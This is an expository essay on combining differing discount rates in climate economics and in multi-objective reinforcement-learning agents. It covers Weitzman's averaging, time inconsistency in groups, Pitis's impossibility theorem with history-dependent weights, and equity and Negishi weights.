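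Christian Gollier noticed in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result. A dollar invested for a century grows to $4 at 1.4% and to $211 at 5.5%. The average is $108, which corresponds to a rate of 4.8%, and over longer periods this rate climbs towards the highest one. Gollier and Weitzman later resolved the puzzle together. The rate should decline once the calculation accounts for how people would adjust their consumption, and therefore how much an extra dollar would be worth to them in each case.

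Their solution concerns uncertainty about what investments will earn and doesn't explain why a society whose members disagree about ethics should average their discount factors. Jaakkola and Millner (2022) observe in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* that Weitzman's original method lacks a formal foundation in welfare economics.

### Sharing consumption between patient and impatient people

Heal and Millner provide such a foundation for δ. They imagine a group whose members have the same η but different values of δ. A planner divides each year's total consumption among them so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Patient members take less at first and more later, which suits everyone. The question is then which δ a single person would need in order to value the group's total consumption as the group does. The answer changes over time:

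δ*(t) = Σ δᵢ (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) / Σ (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η)

Here wᵢ is the weight the planner gives to person i, and e^(−δᵢt) is that person's discount factor for wellbeing in year t. The expression (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η) is proportional to the person's share of that year's consumption. So the group's δ is an average of its members' δᵢ, weighted by their consumption.

A group might have two equally weighted members, one with Stern's δ of 0.1% and one with Nordhaus's 1.5%, and an η of 2. The members begin with equal shares of consumption, so the group's δ is 0.80%. After 100 years the patient member receives 67% of consumption, and that year's δ is 0.56%. After 300 years the patient member receives 89%, and that year's δ is 0.25%. With the group's rates compounded over the first century, wellbeing in year 100 counts for 51% as much as wellbeing today, compared with 90% at Stern's rate and 23% at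 Nordhaus's.

With η = 1, the formula becomes Weitzman's averaging, applied to δ instead of the whole discount rate. The group's δ then falls faster, to 0.38% after a century. A higher η slows the fall because unequal shares reduce wellbeing more, so the planner lets the shares diverge more gradually.

Heal and Millner tested the formula in a version of the DICE model that the US Environmental Protection Agency had used. For every η between 1 and 3, the combined δ gave an SCC between those from Stern's and Nordhaus's values. Even at η = 3, Stern's δ gave an SCC 74% higher than Nordhaus's, so the compromise still mattered. In *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013), they had already shown that the group's δ also approaches the lowest individual δ when the group decides how much to save, instead of sharing out a fixed income.

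The derivation makes good sense for people who differ in how soon they want to consume. It fits less well when δ is an ethical judgement, which is how Heal and Millner treat it. Stern's δ, for example, is a view about what the living owe to strangers. Nobody who holds that view is asking for 89% of the world's consumption in 300 years, yet the group's δ falls because the derivation assigns them such shares.

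Millner and Heal avoid this difficulty in their later survey by supposing that everyone evaluates the same path of total consumption. If all views share one η, combining them means averaging their discount factors for wellbeing. With equal weights on Stern and Nordhaus, wellbeing in 100 years counts 57% as much as wellbeing today.

### Where the weights come from

If one view discounts much less than another, it can dominate the combined total even when both get equal weight. Suppose that wellbeing stays at one unit a year for ever. The discounted total is about 1,000 units with Stern's δ and about 67 with Nordhaus's, so Stern's view dominates the sum before anyone has compared any policies.

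Millner and Heal therefore make each person's weight proportional to their δ, so that both views contribute the same total when wellbeing is constant. Stern's view gets 6% of the weight and Nordhaus's gets 94%. Wellbeing in 100 years then counts 27% as much as wellbeing today, compared with 57% under equal weights. Both schemes treat the two economists equally, but in different senses, and facts about the climate or the economy can't settle which scheme to use.

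The proportional scheme was meant to be fair to every view, but it gives zero weight to anyone whose δ is zero, which was the most common answer among both economists and philosophers.

Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique propose a method that doesn't require the planner to choose one set of weights. They first rescale the views so that each gives constant wellbeing the same score. The planner then sets a range of acceptable weights and scores each policy with the weights in that range that give it the lowest score. As an invented example, suppose the weight on Stern's view can be anything from 30% to 70%, with the rest on Nordhaus's. A steady policy scores 100 on both views, while a policy of heavy sacrifice scores 130 on Stern's and 80 on Nordhaus's. Equal weights would favour the sacrifice, by 105 to 100. But the sacrifice scores lowest with 70% of the weight on Nordhaus's view,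 which gives it 95, so the planner chooses the steady policy.

Chambers and Echenique derive this rule from a short list of axioms, including a dislike of inequality between generations. It protects people with a minority view from a policy they would find terrible. But somebody still has to choose the range, and a wide range favours whatever people already agree on. The weights also change with the policy, so the rule doesn't give officials a single discount rate to put in a manual.

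Averaging discount factors also gives the most patient people the most influence over how the group values the distant future. If 99 people discount at 5% and one discounts at 0%, the patient person contributes 57% of the group's average value for a benefit 100 years away, and more than 99% for one 200 years away. A negative rate can have an even larger effect. If one of Weitzman's 2,000 respondents had answered −3%, averaging the raw answers would have made preventing $1 million of harm in 300 years worth more than $4 million today. The gamma distribution permits only positive rates, so his results avoid this problem.

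People who discount heavily still have a stake in decisions about the far future, because the money to prevent harm in 2326 has to come from people alive now, and they care a great deal about present spending. A defender could say that they care little about what happens in 300 years, so they lose little by letting others decide about it, and in return they get more say over the next few decades. That would be a good trade if decisions about the far future required no spending now.

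### Letting the median person decide

Majority voting is less sensitive to extreme answers than averaging. If each person prefers policies based on a δ closer to their own, the median person's choice beats any alternative, because more than half the group would oppose moving away from it in either direction. Someone who prefers 0.3% gains nothing by answering 0%, because both are below the economists' median of 0.5% and the median stays the same. Under Weitzman's averaging, the same exaggeration would pull the combined rate down.

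But climate policy involves a whole path of consumption, and paths can't be ordered along a line. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed that majority votes on paths can cycle, as in the example of three voters and options A, B and C. Millner and Heal avoid these cycles by having each generation vote only on its own consumption, while anticipating how later generations will vote. The outcome is the path the median person would have chosen alone. If people differ only in δ and have η = 1, a majority always prefers this outcome to the one a committee would reach by adding up weighted scores, whatever the weights.

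At the economists' median δ of 0.5%, wellbeing in 100 years counts 61% as much as wellbeing today. The median rate stays the same however far ahead one looks, so a declining rate comes from averaging discount factors, not from disagreement alone.

The result no longer holds when people also differ in η, because a group that varies in two dimensions may not have a median member. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, when they ran DICE with the values of δ and η that 173 of the surveyed economists had given. Their "median expert view" comes from running the model once with the median δ and the median η. Their "median expert path" comes from running it separately with each economist's values and taking the median result in each year.

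They also updated the model's climate science and raised its estimate of the damage from 3°C of warming from 2.1% to 6.7% of world output. Nordhaus had recommended a path that reached 3.5°C by 2100. With the updates, but still using his δ and η, the recommended path reached 2.2°C. The median expert path reached 2.0°C, and the median expert view led to 1.7°C. With deeper cuts in other greenhouse gases, these last two figures fell to 1.8°C and 1.5°C.

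Most of the change therefore came from evidence about the climate and the damage from warming. Ethics had more influence in the original model, where switching to the experts' values lowered the recommended warming by 0.5°C or 1.1°C without any other update. The share of the change attributed to ethics depends on whether the ethics are changed first or last.

The gap between the two medians is more troubling. In the comparison by Nesje and colleagues, the economists' median view gave an SCC of $227 for 2020, while the median of their separate runs gave $130. Hänsel and colleagues cite voting theory in support of both methods, so it can't be used to choose between them. Taking the median of each parameter separately can also produce a combination that nobody believes in. None of the philosophers, for example, held both of the values in the median philosopher's view.

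Hänsel and colleagues have a more robust result that doesn't need a combined rate. In their updated model, about three-quarters of the experts' views lead to a policy that keeps warming within 2°C, and about a third lead to one that meets 1.5°C. A minister can understand these figures without trusting any formula for merging the views, and can see how many experts disagree. The method works for a yes-or-no question about a target, but it doesn't produce a carbon price.

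### Planners who might change their minds

Antony Millner took a different approach in 2020, which leaves everyone's view as it is and asks for some humility. A non-dogmatic planner admits that they may hold a different view in future, and counts the future as that later self would count it. Jaakkola and Millner write the value of a policy for a planner with view i as

Vᵢ(now) = Uᵢ(now) + [1 / (1 + δᵢ)] × Σⱼ pᵢⱼ Vⱼ(next year)

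where Uᵢ is this year's wellbeing as view i measures it, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that the planner moves from view i to view j by next year. If that chance is zero, this is the standard calculation with one δ and one η.

Suppose that one planner has Stern's δ and another has Nordhaus's, that they agree on η, and that each has a 2.5% chance every year of adopting the other's view. The first planner then values wellbeing in 100 years at 55% of wellbeing today, and the second at 42%. Without the chance of switching, the figures would be 90% and 23%. The gap narrows because each planner takes account of the views they may hold later, and over a long enough period their starting view hardly matters. In the very long run, both discount wellbeing at about 0.7% a year, close to the average of their two values of δ. Under Weitzman's method, the long-run rate would instead fall to Stern's lower δ.

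Jaakkola and Millner used 173 economists' values and their own version of DICE to measure how the SCC changes when planners expect to change their minds. They sorted the values into ten clusters to make the calculation manageable. When planners never expected to change their minds, SCCs ran from $3 to $459 a tonne. With one expected change every 40 years, the range was almost five times narrower, from $27 to $126. With one every ten years, it was $46 to $96. The narrowing was even greater when they left out the most extreme tenth of the sample, so it does not depend on a few eccentric answers.

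This small concession produces a striking amount of agreement, but it doesn't guarantee it. Two planners who agree on the SCC for different reasons can move apart once they allow for a change of mind. The result also depends on which views planners are assumed to adopt when they change their minds. In the main calculation, they are more likely to adopt views that more economists hold. All planners expect to draw their future opinions from the same pool, so the survey's distribution of views largely determines how much each view counts, as explicit weights do in the other methods. Jaakkola and Millner also tried making planners more likely to move to views similar to their own and got broadly similar results.

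A more basic doubt is whether planners should defer to their future selves at all. Someone who expects to be persuaded by a better argument has reason to take the later opinion seriously. But someone who thinks it wrong to count future people for less, and who fears becoming more selfish with age, has no reason to give that later self any influence now, and might well want to restrict that self's choices in advance. The formula includes only the probability of a change, not whether the change is an improvement. Non-dogmatism seems most convincing for people who suspect they might be wrong.

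### Measurement errors and moral views

Mark Freeman and Ben Groom pointed out in 2015 that combining discount rates depends on whether experts' answers differ only because of errors, as repeated measurements of the same table would. If Weitzman's respondents were all forecasting one true interest rate, with independent errors, a spread of 3 percentage points among 2,000 forecasts would leave the average accurate to roughly a tenth of a point. There would be hardly any uncertainty about the rate, and so hardly any reason for it to decline. Averaging discount factors gives a sharply falling rate only if people's answers reflect real differences that more answers would not remove.

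So Weitzman's averaging does not treat moral views as errors. Averaging the rates themselves comes closer to doing so, because it discards the spread. The median can be used either to make a good estimate when some measurements are wildly wrong or to settle a vote fairly. If a survey reports a median of 2%, readers can't tell from that figure which use is intended.

The surveys make it hard to separate forecasts from moral views. Drupp and colleagues asked how far the discount rate should depend on justice towards future generations and how far on expected returns to financial assets. About 80% of the economists wanted both to count, and on average they gave justice 62% of the weight. A typical answer of 2% is therefore part forecast and part moral view. A government would do better to ask for the parts separately. It could then pool the growth forecasts, check them against later events and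 give more weight to people whose forecasts had been accurate. None of that is possible for δ, which would need a vote or one of the other procedures for sharing influence.

People who think there is a correct δ will reject this division. If they believe that discounting future wellbeing is plainly unjust, they will see a compromise at 0.5% as less unjust, but still unjust. Millner and Heal reply that thoughtful, well-informed economists have held both positions, with Pigou, Solow and Stern on one side and Arrow, Samuelson and Nordhaus on the other. They think none of these economists is likely to have made an elementary mistake. That is a good reason to doubt one's own view. But if the aim is to find the truth despite that doubt, each argument should be weighted by its quality, and the number of people who hold it matters much less. Weighting views by how many people hold them makes more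 sense as a way for people to share power over a decision that binds them all.

The result then depends on whose views are counted. Heal and Millner weight each δ by how common it is in the population and appeal to democratic tradition, but their worked example splits all the weight between two famous economists. Respondents to the larger survey were chosen by where they had published, which Drupp and colleagues acknowledge may leave out people from developing countries, who have a great deal at stake in climate policy. None of these methods includes the views of future generations. Feng and Ke considered a planner who also respects those views and whose plans must stay consistent over time, which the other methods do not guarantee. In most cases, such a planner must be more patient than the most patient person alive.

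Several respondents doubted that experts should settle the matter. One philosopher quoted by Nesje and colleagues wrote that "the discount rate should be deliberated politically". Experts can still inform that deliberation. Economists can show that a low δ may require very high saving, and philosophers can test whether a principle still looks acceptable when applied to other cases. Voters who heard both might change their minds about δ, but neither kind of expertise gives anyone a larger share of the vote.

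## Why groups with different time horizons break their own plans, and what this means for AI agents

Suppose a committee gives equal weight to Stern's δ of 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%, and averages their discount factors for wellbeing. In 2026 it considers a plan that would reduce people's wellbeing by 80 units in 2126 and raise it by 100 units in 2176. Seen from 2026, a unit in 2176 counts for 86% as much as a unit in 2126, so the committee approves the plan. In 2126 a new committee also weights the two views equally. A benefit 50 years away now counts for only 71% as much as a present one, so the new committee cancels the plan, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their mind about δ.

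Neither view leads to this reversal on its own. A delay of 50 years takes away 5% of a benefit's value with Stern's δ and about 52% with Nordhaus's, whatever the year. The reversal comes from averaging the two views. In the 2026 calculation, Nordhaus's view contributes only a fifth of the total value of wellbeing in 2126, because that wellbeing has been discounted at his rate for a century. In the 2126 committee's calculation, its share is back to a half. The committees therefore lack time consistency, the property that a plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps arrive.

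### No compromise rate will do

The same reversal can happen within two days. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume and choose whatever gives them the most total wellbeing. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies wellbeing by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. If they can have 10 units of wellbeing each today or 15 each tomorrow, the totals are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If the choice is instead between 10 each tomorrow and 15 each the day after, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10.

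Jackson and Yariv prove that when a group adds up the wellbeing of people who differ only in patience, the group is always more impatient about immediate choices than about distant ones. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives wellbeing t periods from now a weight of 1/(1 + t). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe individuals who procrastinate.

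Their main theorem also covers other ways of combining preferences. It assumes that everyone evaluates the same stream of consumption, that each person discounts at a constant rate, and that the group scores streams with a smooth formula. It also assumes unanimity, meaning that the group prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do. If people's discount factors differ, a time-consistent group must then use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group's preferences must be the same as that person's.

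A group that agrees on a discount rate between its members' rates and sticks to it can end up rejecting a change that every member wants. Jackson and Yariv show this with an extreme case. One member cares only about the first period (a discount factor of 0), the other cares about all periods equally (a factor of 1), and the group settles on 0.5. Suppose a change would add 1 unit of wellbeing in the first period, remove 6 in the second and add 6 in the third. Each member would gain 1 unit by their own discount factor, but the group's formula gives 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group rejects the change. A similar example exists for any compromise between any two discount factors, as long as there are at least three periods. With only two periods, the average factor works.

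In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) also asked people to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Blue, red and grey tokens stood for three dates, so nobody had to wait. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. Three-quarters of the choosers favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the paper's definition.

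The experiment is weaker evidence of plan-breaking than it appears from these figures. The participants made one-off choices between fixed payment streams, and nobody asked them to reconsider after the first payment. If asked, they may well have kept to their plans.

### When patient members gain influence

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) make that objection to the experiment and a related one to the theorem. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also requires the group to rank future plans in the same way whatever the date, a property Millner and Heal call time invariance. For one person with a constant discount rate, time consistency and time invariance always go together, but a group that gives up time invariance can be consistent without a dictator.

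To do so it has to change its members' weights every year. If wᵢ is member i's weight at the start, the weight after τ years must be

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢ (1 + δᵢ)^(−τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ (1 + δⱼ)^(−τ)

The original plan multiplied member i's wellbeing in year τ by wᵢ(1 + δᵢ)^(−τ). A later committee will agree with the plan only if it weights the members in the same proportions. In the example, the weight on Stern's view rises from 50% to 80% after a century and 94% after two. With the 80% weight, the committee of 2126 values the benefit in 2176 at 86% of one in 2126, as the committee of 2026 did, so the plan goes ahead.

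Patient views thus gain weight simply because time passes. Millner and Heal defend this with the example of Ada and Bertha, twins who split an inheritance equally. Ada spends quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, Bertha has more money left, and a planner who still gave the twins equal weight would hand some of it to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. Under the shifting weights, Bertha keeps her savings. Millner and Heal show that these weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's wellbeing over the whole period since the inheritance, including what she has already enjoyed.

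There is some evidence that families behave like this. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues that strongly rejected a model with one discount rate and fixed weights. A model with different rates and shifting weights fitted the data considerably better.

The argument is much weaker when the group's members are replaced over time. Millner and Heal's second example is a country with an oil field that will last for generations. In each generation, some citizens want to extract the oil quickly and others want to leave more for later. An impatient citizen in 2126 got nothing from the oil that impatient citizens burned in 2026, so reducing that person's influence to make up for it would penalise them for other people's consumption.

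Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide according to its own members' views, but they leave open whether it should. In their later survey, they add that it would be "excessively demanding" to require groups separated by decades or centuries to agree.

If each generation does decide afresh, it can at least anticipate what later ones will do, as in Millner and Heal's voting scheme. They find that if each generation's committee adds up weighted scores instead of voting, and η = 1, the committees follow the same path as a single planner whose δ is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' values of δ. For Stern and Nordhaus, that mean is 0.19% with equal weights and 0.8% with weights proportional to δ. Anticipating later decisions prevents disappointment but doesn't remove the inefficiency, because every committee would still prefer another path, which the next committee wouldn't follow.

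### Including the views of people not yet born

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) keeps both time consistency and time invariance but changes the unanimity condition. The planner is required to approve a plan only when everyone in every generation prefers it. This gives the planner more freedom, because the people of 2026 and the people of 2126 will often disagree about how much to leave for 2126. The planner must also give some weight to each person in every generation.

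A simple case shows why the planner has to be more patient than the people whose views it combines. Suppose each generation consists of one person, who counts the next generation's wellbeing at 0.8 and the one after that at 0.64. The planner wants to use 0.9 and 0.81. The first person's views fall 0.1 short of the planner's figure for the second generation, so the planner makes up the difference by giving the second person's views a weight of 0.1. That also adds 0.08 for the third generation, whose own views then need a weight of 0.09. All the weights are positive, so the planner respects everyone. To use 0.7 for the second generation instead, the planner would have to give the second person a weight of −0.1, which means counting that person's wishes against them.

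When each generation has several people, how patient the planner must be depends on how much their tastes differ. Feng and Ke find that if everyone has the same utility function, the planner need only be more patient than the least patient person. But if no person's utility function can be built by adding up multiples of other people's, the calculation has to work for each person separately, so the planner must be more patient than everybody, provided the time horizon is long enough. Feng and Ke call this second case generic, since exact matches between people's tastes would be a coincidence.

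For the committee in the example, this means a δ below 0.1%. This supports near-zero discounting without relying on Stern's ethical principle, but it has awkward consequences. Many economists in the survey by Drupp and colleagues chose a δ of zero, so a planner more patient than all of them would need a negative δ, which counts wellbeing for more the later it comes. Such a planner must also sometimes overrule everyone alive, because by Jackson and Yariv's theorem, a consistent planner who always followed the unanimous wishes of the living would have to let one person decide.

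### The agent that always starts tomorrow

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent usually tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards at each step. This sum has the same mathematical form as an economist's welfare function. The discount factor γ equals 1/(1 + δ), where δ applies per step instead of per year.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that serves several people or objectives at once, such as a household robot working for a married couple. When earlier researchers combined objectives, they gave them all the same discount factor without justifying the choice. Pitis examines what happens if the factors differ.

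In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play brings a reward of 0.5, and the play objective has a discount factor of 0.5. Work brings a reward of 0.3, and the work objective has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two objectives' values:

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
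| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. Play is worth more than work at the current step (0.5 versus 0.3), but work is worth more at the next step (0.27 versus 0.25) and at every step after that. So the agent plays and plans to start work at the next step. When that step arrives, the agent recalculates, and play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Although the agent chooses the best plan each time, it ends up playing at every step, which is the worst plan in the table.

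Better forecasting would not help this agent. Playing now does not make later work harder or less rewarding, so the agent would still prefer 0.5 to 0.3 now even if it knew it would play at every later step.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the problem extends beyond these numbers. No method of combining objectives can meet four conditions at once if the objectives' discount factors may differ and there are at least three sufficiently different courses of action. First, each objective and the agent's overall ranking of plans must follow expected utility theory and be time-consistent. Second, the agent must be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is. Third, the method must work for any combination of objectives. Fourth, each objective must make some difference to the result.

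The indifference condition is weaker than Jackson and Yariv's unanimity. Pitis chose it so that an agent could go against a preference it ought not to serve. If a sociopath wants something and everyone else is indifferent, the agent may do the opposite.

The proof compares two ways of valuing the same change. Suppose an agent serves two objectives with weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Harsanyi's theorem requires the agent's value to be a weighted sum of theirs, and time consistency requires the agent to have a discount factor γ of its own. A change of plan from the next step onwards would then be worth x to the first objective and y to the second. The agent can discount each value and then add them, or add them and then discount the total. Both must give the same answer:

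w₁γ₁x + w₂γ₂y = γ(w₁x + w₂y)

For a change that makes no difference to the first objective, x = 0, so the equation holds only if γ = γ₂. Similarly, a change that makes no difference to the second objective requires γ = γ₁. The two discount factors must therefore be equal, although the theorem allows them to differ.

The argument assumes that the agent's value depends only on its present situation and what it does from then on. Researchers call rewards Markovian if they depend only on the current state and action. In the example, an agent that has already played is in the same state as one that has not, so its rewards cannot give it a reason to stop playing.

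A developer could avoid the problem by imposing one discount factor on every objective, and Pitis asks whether some "objective" time preference might justify this. But someone has to choose the factor, which leads back to the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. A single factor also misrepresents people who differ in how long they are willing to wait.

### Giving the agent a memory

Pitis fixes the problem by letting the weights depend on what has happened so far. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by γᵢ/γ. If the agent's own γ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.56 after one step. Playing is then worth 0.28 and working 0.3, so the agent starts work as planned. After ten steps, the weight on play is about 0.003.

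This is Millner and Heal's formula in different notation, derived in machine learning research. Pitis proves that it satisfies all the conditions once the agent's ranking can depend on its history. Although the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, the agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective, which summarizes everything about the past that affects the weights.

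The ethical problem is larger. The agent's initial preferences govern everything it does later, and the most patient objective eventually dominates. That may be fair when a robot serves the same couple for years, for the same reason it is fair to Ada and Bertha. A public service whose users keep changing looks more like the oil field, because new users would inherit weights that reflect what earlier users received. The comparison with Millner and Heal's two examples is an inference, but it suggests that developers need to know whether an agent will serve a fixed group before they choose how its memory should work.

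The theorem also does not determine γ. Pitis suggests using the highest of the objectives' discount factors or rescaling the weights to sum to 1 at every step. But he regards the choice as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Letting old plans fade

An agent could instead aim for the best average result over all the dates at which somebody might judge it. In the example, it would then always work, which is worth 3.00 at every date. But this misses an improvement, because playing once at the start raises the value at the first date to 3.20 without lowering it at any later date.

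Pitis considers two compromises. The simpler one resets the weights after a fixed number of steps. The first decision-maker loses little, because they discount the distant future heavily. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 steps, that decision-maker is already better off than if it had always worked, whatever happens afterwards. But the agent goes back to play at every reset. An agent that lost its running weights whenever a session ended would do the same by accident.

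The second compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, lets old weights fade gradually. At each step the agent calculates

new weight = m × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − m) × fresh weight

where m is between 0 and 1, and the fresh weight reflects what people want now. At m = 1 the agent follows its original plan for ever, and at m = 0 it ignores the past.

Pitis tries this on a version of the example in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the original preference for play changes to a preference for playing only once every ten steps. The last column of the table gives the value of the outcome according to the preferences held at the first step.

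| m | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At m = 0.9, the first decision-maker gives up about 3% of the best possible value, and later ones get what they want after 15 steps instead of never. That seems a good trade-off, but the example favors it because the early preferences discount the distant future so heavily. A first decision-maker with Stern's δ would lose much more by letting others take over. The agent also gives up strict time consistency, so people who rely on its original plan can't be sure the agent will follow it. And somebody has to choose m, which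 determines how long earlier users' wishes bind later ones.

Pitis proved both the impossibility theorem and the result that history-dependent weights restore consistency. Historical discounting is only a proposal. Pitis supports it with small worked examples, not trials with deployed agents, and leaves closer study to future work. The extension to language models, which choose their words partly at random, is also less certain because it depends on an assumption about random choice that Pitis adopts for practical reasons and knows has counterexamples.

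A proper test must avoid the weakness of Jackson and Yariv's experiment. A developer could give an agent two users with different time horizons, record its plan, let it carry out the first steps and then check whether it keeps to the rest.

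## Weights for rich and poor

Most of the debate about η has been about future generations, because a high η makes losses to richer descendants count for less. But η also applies to people alive in the same year. If a dollar matters less to someone in 2126 because they will be four times as rich, it also matters less to a Swiss banker today than to a farmer in Mozambique. Climate change does much of its harm in poor countries, so applying η between rich and poor can raise the social cost of carbon (SCC) several times over.

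Economists do this with an equity weight, a multiplier on each person's losses:

equity weight = (c_ref / cᵢ)^η

Here cᵢ is what the person harmed consumes, and c_ref is what a reference person consumes. The formula follows from the welfare function W, in which one more dollar brings a person c^(−η) of wellbeing. Suppose the reference person consumes $50,000 a year and the person harmed consumes $1,000. A dollar lost by the poorer person then counts 50 times as much as one lost by the reference person at η = 1, and 2,500 times as much at η = 2. At η = 1, equal percentage losses count equally, so losing $10 is as bad for the poorer person as losing $500 is for the richer one.

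The weights reflect only that a dollar does more for someone who has little. Their name suggests that they also give the poor extra moral priority, so Kelleher prefers to call them welfare weights, as Zito Guerriero and colleagues note. Someone who thought that poor people's wellbeing deserved extra priority would need to add a further weight.

Leaving out the weights is also an ethical choice. Most modellers use the world's average consumption, which in effect sets η to zero between people alive at the same time while keeping it positive between generations.

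### The choice of reference person

Suppose a flood does $100 of harm to each of these two people, and η = 1. If the richer person is the reference, the total harm is $5,100, because the poorer person's $100 is multiplied by 50. If the poorer person is the reference, the total is $102, because the richer person's $100 counts as $2. Both totals represent the same loss of wellbeing in different units.

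The choice of unit doesn't affect decisions as long as the economist weights costs and benefits in the same way. If the richer person could prevent the harm for $3,000, the cost would be $3,000 in their own dollars and $60 in the poorer person's. Both figures are below the benefit in the same unit, so the measure is worth taking. If the poorer person had to pay $150 instead, the cost would be $7,500 in the richer person's dollars and $150 in their own, which is more than the benefit in both units. Unweighted dollars would have favoured that measure, since the $150 cost is less than the $200 unweighted benefit.

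An official who mixed units by comparing the weighted harm of $5,100 with an unweighted cost of $150 would make the poorer person pay for something that lowers total wellbeing.

### Weights that cancel inequality

Climate models that divide the world into regions have a problem that one-region models like DICE don't. Moving a dollar from someone who consumes $50,000 to someone who consumes $1,000 raises W, whatever happens to the climate. If the model permits such transfers, rich regions send money to poor ones on the highest-scoring path until incomes are equal. Zili Yang and Nordhaus ran into this with RICE, the regional version of DICE. They had added a small channel for sharing technology between regions, and large amounts of capital flowed through it from the richest region.

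The usual solution is to add Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. The modeller first runs the model with no trade or transfers between regions and records how much wellbeing an extra dollar would bring in each region and period. The modeller then weights each region's wellbeing by the inverse of that figure, which makes the weight proportional to c^η, and runs the model again.

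At η = 1, an extra dollar adds a fiftieth as much to the richer person's wellbeing as to the poorer person's. Under Negishi weights, the richer person's wellbeing gets 50 times the weight, so the two effects cancel and the model shows no gain from moving money between them. At η = 2, the richer person's wellbeing has to count 2,500 times as much. A higher η puts more weight on equality, so the Negishi weights must favour the rich more heavily to cancel it.

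The weights come from Negishi, who proved that, with a suitable fixed weight for each person, maximising the weighted sum of wellbeing gives the same outcome as competitive markets, given what everyone owns at the start. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) lists RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH among the models that use such weights. The modellers also had practical reasons for using them. They thought large transfers between countries were politically unrealistic, and they wanted one carbon price everywhere, so that the world would cut emissions wherever it was cheapest.

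Klaus Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, conceded that moving capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare. But they worried that, without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants to use a model to study carbon prices.

Stanton objects that the modellers are inconsistent about whether a dollar matters less to the rich. They accept that it does when they compare generations, which lowers the value of preventing future damage, but suppress the idea when they compare regions, where it would call for redistribution. Few people who use the results know this, because the technical descriptions tend to mention equal "shadow prices of capital" and leave out that the wellbeing of rich people counts for more.

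The modellers' defence also does not fully justify using Negishi weights. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's paper points out that even if redistribution is impossible, governments can still judge climate policies by their effect on wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. A modeller can rule out transfers with a separate constraint. Negishi weights also prevent transfers, but they make a flood in Bangladesh count for no more than a flood in Belgium that causes the same dollar damage.

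Lang tested this alternative in RICE, with equal weights on everyone's wellbeing and no transfers. When all countries had to charge the same carbon price, the best price for 2025 was about 15% higher than with Negishi weights. When prices could differ, rich countries charged more and the poorest less, and total emissions were 21% lower.

Lang also shows that equal weights could in theory have lowered the price. They raise it only if poorer countries would choose a higher worldwide price than richer ones. In RICE, poorer countries would do so, mainly because of Africa, which has the fastest-growing population and suffers the most from each additional tonne. Africa's preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

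When prices differ between countries, the world pays more dollars per tonne avoided. If cutting a tonne costs $100 in a rich country and $20 in a poor one, the poor country's cut is cheaper in money, but at a weight of 50 its $20 is a greater sacrifice. It would be best for the rich country to pay the poor one to make the cut, but the model rules out that kind of transfer.

Negishi weights also cause a more technical problem. Negishi's theorem gives each person one fixed weight, but RICE changes the weights every period. A region whose weight rises over time behaves as if it cared more about its own future than its δ implies, which distorts how much it saves. Lang cites work showing that the result is not efficient in the sense that originally justified the weights.

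### Gains that could pay for the losses

Many economists defend unweighted dollars on other grounds. Around 1940, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Suppose a policy earns the richer person $300 and costs the poorer person $200. It passes the test, because the richer person could hand over $200 and keep $100. With equity weights and η = 1, the poorer person's loss counts as $10,000, so the policy fails badly. The Kaldor–Hicks test is attractive because it seems to avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's.

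Amartya Sen replied, in a passage that Stanton quotes, that such tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the richer person pays, both are better off and nobody needs a special test to approve the policy. If the richer person keeps the money, knowing that compensation was possible is little comfort to the poorer person.

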